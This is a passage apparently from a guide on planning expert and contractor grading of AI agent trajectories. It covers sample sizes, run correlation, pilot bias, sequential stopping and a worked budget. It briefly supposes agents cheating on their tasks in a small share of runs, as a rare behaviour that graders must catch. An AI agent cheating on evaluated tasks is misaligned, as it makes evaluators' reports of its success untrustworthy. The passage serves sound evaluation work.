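To show that contractors miss fewer than 5% of cheating attempts, the evaluator needs 59 cases of real cheating, and the contractors must have caught all of them. If an agent cheats in 2% of trajectories, finding 59 cases takes 2,950 random draws on average, and roughly 3,600 for a 95% chance of having enough. The 2,000 trajectories in the running example would contain only about 40 cases, so even grading all of them wouldn't be enough. The evaluator would have to run the agent more, induce cheating or accept a weaker claim.

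Corrected estimates of rare behaviours also gain little from cheap grades. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* tested this on skin images, 1.8% of which showed melanoma. Detecting a one-percentage-point change in that rate would take 1,334 confirmed diagnoses without predictions and 1,296 with the best of three predictors. That predictor ranked images by risk fairly well, but its $\rho^2$ was still below 0.05.

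### Repeated runs of the same task

Repeated runs of one task add less information than independent runs, as with the correlated verdicts described earlier. With $m$ runs per task and a correlation of $\rho_t$ between them, the variance is multiplied by the design effect. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, gives this effect as $1+(m-1)\rho_t$. If 200 graded trajectories are four runs each of 50 tasks and the correlation is 0.5, the design effect is 2.5 and the 200 trajectories are equivalent to 80 independent ones.

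A correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task is realistic for whether an agent succeeds. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran agents up to 64 times on each question of two benchmarks. The correlation was between 0.30 and 0.77 on GAIA, which tests reasoning and tool use, and between 0.50 and 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests retrieval. With four runs per task, the GAIA range means that 200 trajectories would give as much information as 60 to 105 independent ones. An AI judge scored the answers, so its consistent mistakes may have contributed to the correlation.

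These figures describe the agent's success, but for an agreement rate, the relevant correlation is how often contractors repeat the same mistake across runs of one task. There seem to be no published estimates of this, so a pilot should include a few tasks with several graded runs each.

For a fixed number of runs, more tasks are better than more runs per task. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues, 400 runs spread over 100 tasks give a 68% smaller standard error than 400 runs on ten tasks. If the running example's 2,000 trajectories were ten runs of each of 200 tasks, with a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task, they would be equivalent to about 364 independent attempts. A five-point margin for new tasks takes about 369, so experts would fall just short of it even if they graded every trajectory.

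### Separate certificates and small differences

A certificate for the whole pool doesn't certify each contractor, domain or agent in it. Certifying ten contractors individually by the zero-disagreement rule takes 590 expert grades. If all ten truly disagreed with the experts on 5% of trajectories, there would still be about a 40% chance of at least one passing. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 104 grades per contractor, or 1,040 in total. Few projects can obtain that many expert grades, so it makes more sense to certify the pool and use individual results only to decide whose work to read next.

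The number of grades needed to compare two agents grows with the inverse square of the difference between their pass rates. With 2,000 contractor-graded trajectories per agent and a $\rho^2$ of 0.55, detecting a difference between pass rates of 40% and 50% takes about 195 expert grades per agent. Detecting a difference between 40% and 45% takes about 1,200. For 40% and 42%, each agent would need an effective sample size of about 9,500, so even expert grades on all 2,000 trajectories would not be enough.

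Differences of two points are common in published results, and they may be noise even with perfect grading. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 trajectories by running coding agents ten times on each of 500 tasks. The best and worst of an agent's ten runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 points, depending on the agent and its settings. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the researchers estimated with a power analysis that detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs of the benchmark, and a one-point gain about 36. That is 4,500 or 18,000 trajectories per agent. They scored all 60,000 of their trajectories with automatic tests, which an evaluator who needs human grades can't do.

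Comparing two agents requires fewer expert-graded tasks if both agents attempt the same tasks and experts grade both attempts at each sampled task. If the two agents' results have a correlation of 0.5 across tasks, this roughly halves the number of tasks that experts need to grade. How much the contractors' grades help then depends on how well they track the difference between two attempts at the same task. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* warns that this can be quite different from how well contractors grade each agent separately.

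### When a pilot looks too good

All these plans depend on numbers the evaluator doesn't know yet and usually estimates from a small pilot. Suppose the target is a five-point margin on the corrected pass rate, which takes an effective sample size of 369. If the true $\rho^2$ is 0.55, experts need to grade 187 trajectories. But a pilot of 50 could easily give an estimate of $\rho^2$ anywhere between 0.3 and 0.8.

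If the pilot gives 0.75, the formula gives a sample size of only 107 expert grades. Those grades are really equivalent to about 220, so the margin of error will be 6.5 points instead of five. A properly calculated interval from the main gold set will show the larger margin, but by then the experts may have moved on to other work.

Pilots tend to overestimate $\rho^2$. If an evaluator tries three contractor pools and keeps the one with the highest correlation, that correlation is probably high partly by luck. Pilot tasks may also be easier to grade than the rest. Kim lists small samples, overfitting and unrepresentative pilots as reasons for overestimating $\rho^2$, and advises planning with a deliberately low value or trying a range of values. Planning with $\rho^2 = 0.40$ instead of 0.55 raises the number of expert grades needed from 187 to 239.

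Mani and colleagues propose a similar approach to deciding whether to use a correction at all. The evaluator chooses a range of plausible values for the cheap grader's accuracy, then uses their exact variance formula to find which estimator is best across that range. In their example, no method was best across the whole range with 20 gold items, but the weighted correction was best throughout with 50.

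### Stopping early

Sequential stopping makes the evaluator less dependent on a pilot, because they can check results as they arrive. But *CELEUS* (2026), a paper on efficient model evaluation, points out that repeatedly checking an ordinary interval causes the same problem as repeated significance tests. The evaluator should use an e-process instead.

Suppose the evaluator wants to show that contractors disagree with experts on less than 5% of trajectories, and hopes the true rate is about 1%. The evaluator starts with $1 and multiplies it by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, after each agreement and by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2, after each disagreement. The contractors pass if the total reaches $20, which has at most a 5% chance of ever happening if the true rate is 5% or more. Passing takes 73 trajectories with no disagreements, 113 with one and 153 with two.

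The fixed plans needed 59, 93 and 124 trajectories, but the evaluator had to choose among them in advance. Here, contractors with a true disagreement rate of 1% will almost certainly pass eventually, after about 120 trajectories on average. At a 13% rate, the money would typically fall to about half a cent after 30 trajectories, and the evaluator could give up early without increasing the risk of a false certificate.

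The number of trajectories needed depends heavily on the method. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simpler bound that is also valid at any stopping time. With that bound, showing that the disagreement rate is below 5% would take about 1,220 agreements in a row.

Stopping early is less useful for estimating a rate to a set precision. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, combined AI judges' verdicts with human labels. They drew at least the first 30 items for human labeling uniformly at random, then chose the rest adaptively. On a set of chatbot comparisons, where an AI judge agreed with people about 62% of the time, their method needed about 870 human labels to estimate that rate with an interval 10 points wide. The best rival method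 needed about 1,100.

An evaluator who fixed the sample size in advance could have got the same width from about 360 random human labels, without any AI judges. So being free to stop at any time more than doubled the number of human labels needed. The extra labels are worthwhile when the evaluator needs to decide whether a result meets a threshold and the answer may be clear early. For a published pass rate, fixing the number of grades in advance, using a cautious $\rho^2$, usually takes fewer grades.

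### A budget for the running example

Suppose the 2,000 trajectories are attempts at separate tasks, and the evaluator wants to estimate how often the agent would succeed at such tasks, to within five percentage points. The expert standard is the verdict of one trained expert using the final rubric. Experts disagree with each other on 18% of trajectories, and a third expert settles each dispute.

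| Part of the budget | Trajectories | Expert readings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot, read by two experts | 50 | 109 |
| Main gold set | 240 | 240 |
| Second readings of 60 from the main set | none extra | 71 |
| Monitoring 5% of the next 2,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 390 | 520 |

At 20 to 30 minutes per reading, the total is between 173 and 260 hours.

The pilot uses spare runs of the same agent. Its main purpose is to find unclear rules in the rubric, so its grades don't count towards the main gold set. It also gives rough estimates of $\rho^2$ and of how long experts take to grade.

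The main gold set is 240 randomly chosen trajectories, a size based on a $\rho^2$ of 0.40. If the true $\rho^2$ is 0.55, the margin of error will be 4.5 points. Experts should spread this grading over the whole project. If the true gap between contractor and expert grades is 5 points, contractors would have about a 70% chance of passing the equivalence test with a 10-point margin using this set. The set would be too small to certify how well contractors notice rare behaviours.

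A second expert reads 60 randomly drawn trajectories to check how reliable the expert standard is. This would estimate the experts' agreement with one another to within about 10 points, which is enough to reveal a serious problem with the rubric. If the standard requires two experts, and a third for disputes, gold and monitoring trajectories need an average of 2.18 readings each, and the total rises to about 850 readings, or 283 to 425 hours.

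Monitoring at 5% will reveal a collapse in grading fairly soon, but a doubling of wrongful passes could take another 2,000 trajectories to show up. A new agent would usually need its own gold set.

The evaluator should also check that the contractor grades are worth what they cost. In this example, 2,000 contractor grades reduce the expert grades needed for a five-point margin from 369 to 187. If they were used only to estimate the pass rate, those 2,000 grades would save money only if each cost less than about an eleventh as much as an expert grade. If each costs a tenth as much, the cheapest plan is for contractors to grade about 780 trajectories and experts to grade 226 of those.

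If expert time runs short, shrinking the main gold set is better than dropping the second readings or the monitoring. Cutting the set from 240 trajectories to 120 widens the margin from 4.5 points to about 6.1, which readers can see in the published interval. The interval would not show disagreement among the experts, which the second readings detect, or a change in how the contractors grade, which the monitoring detects.
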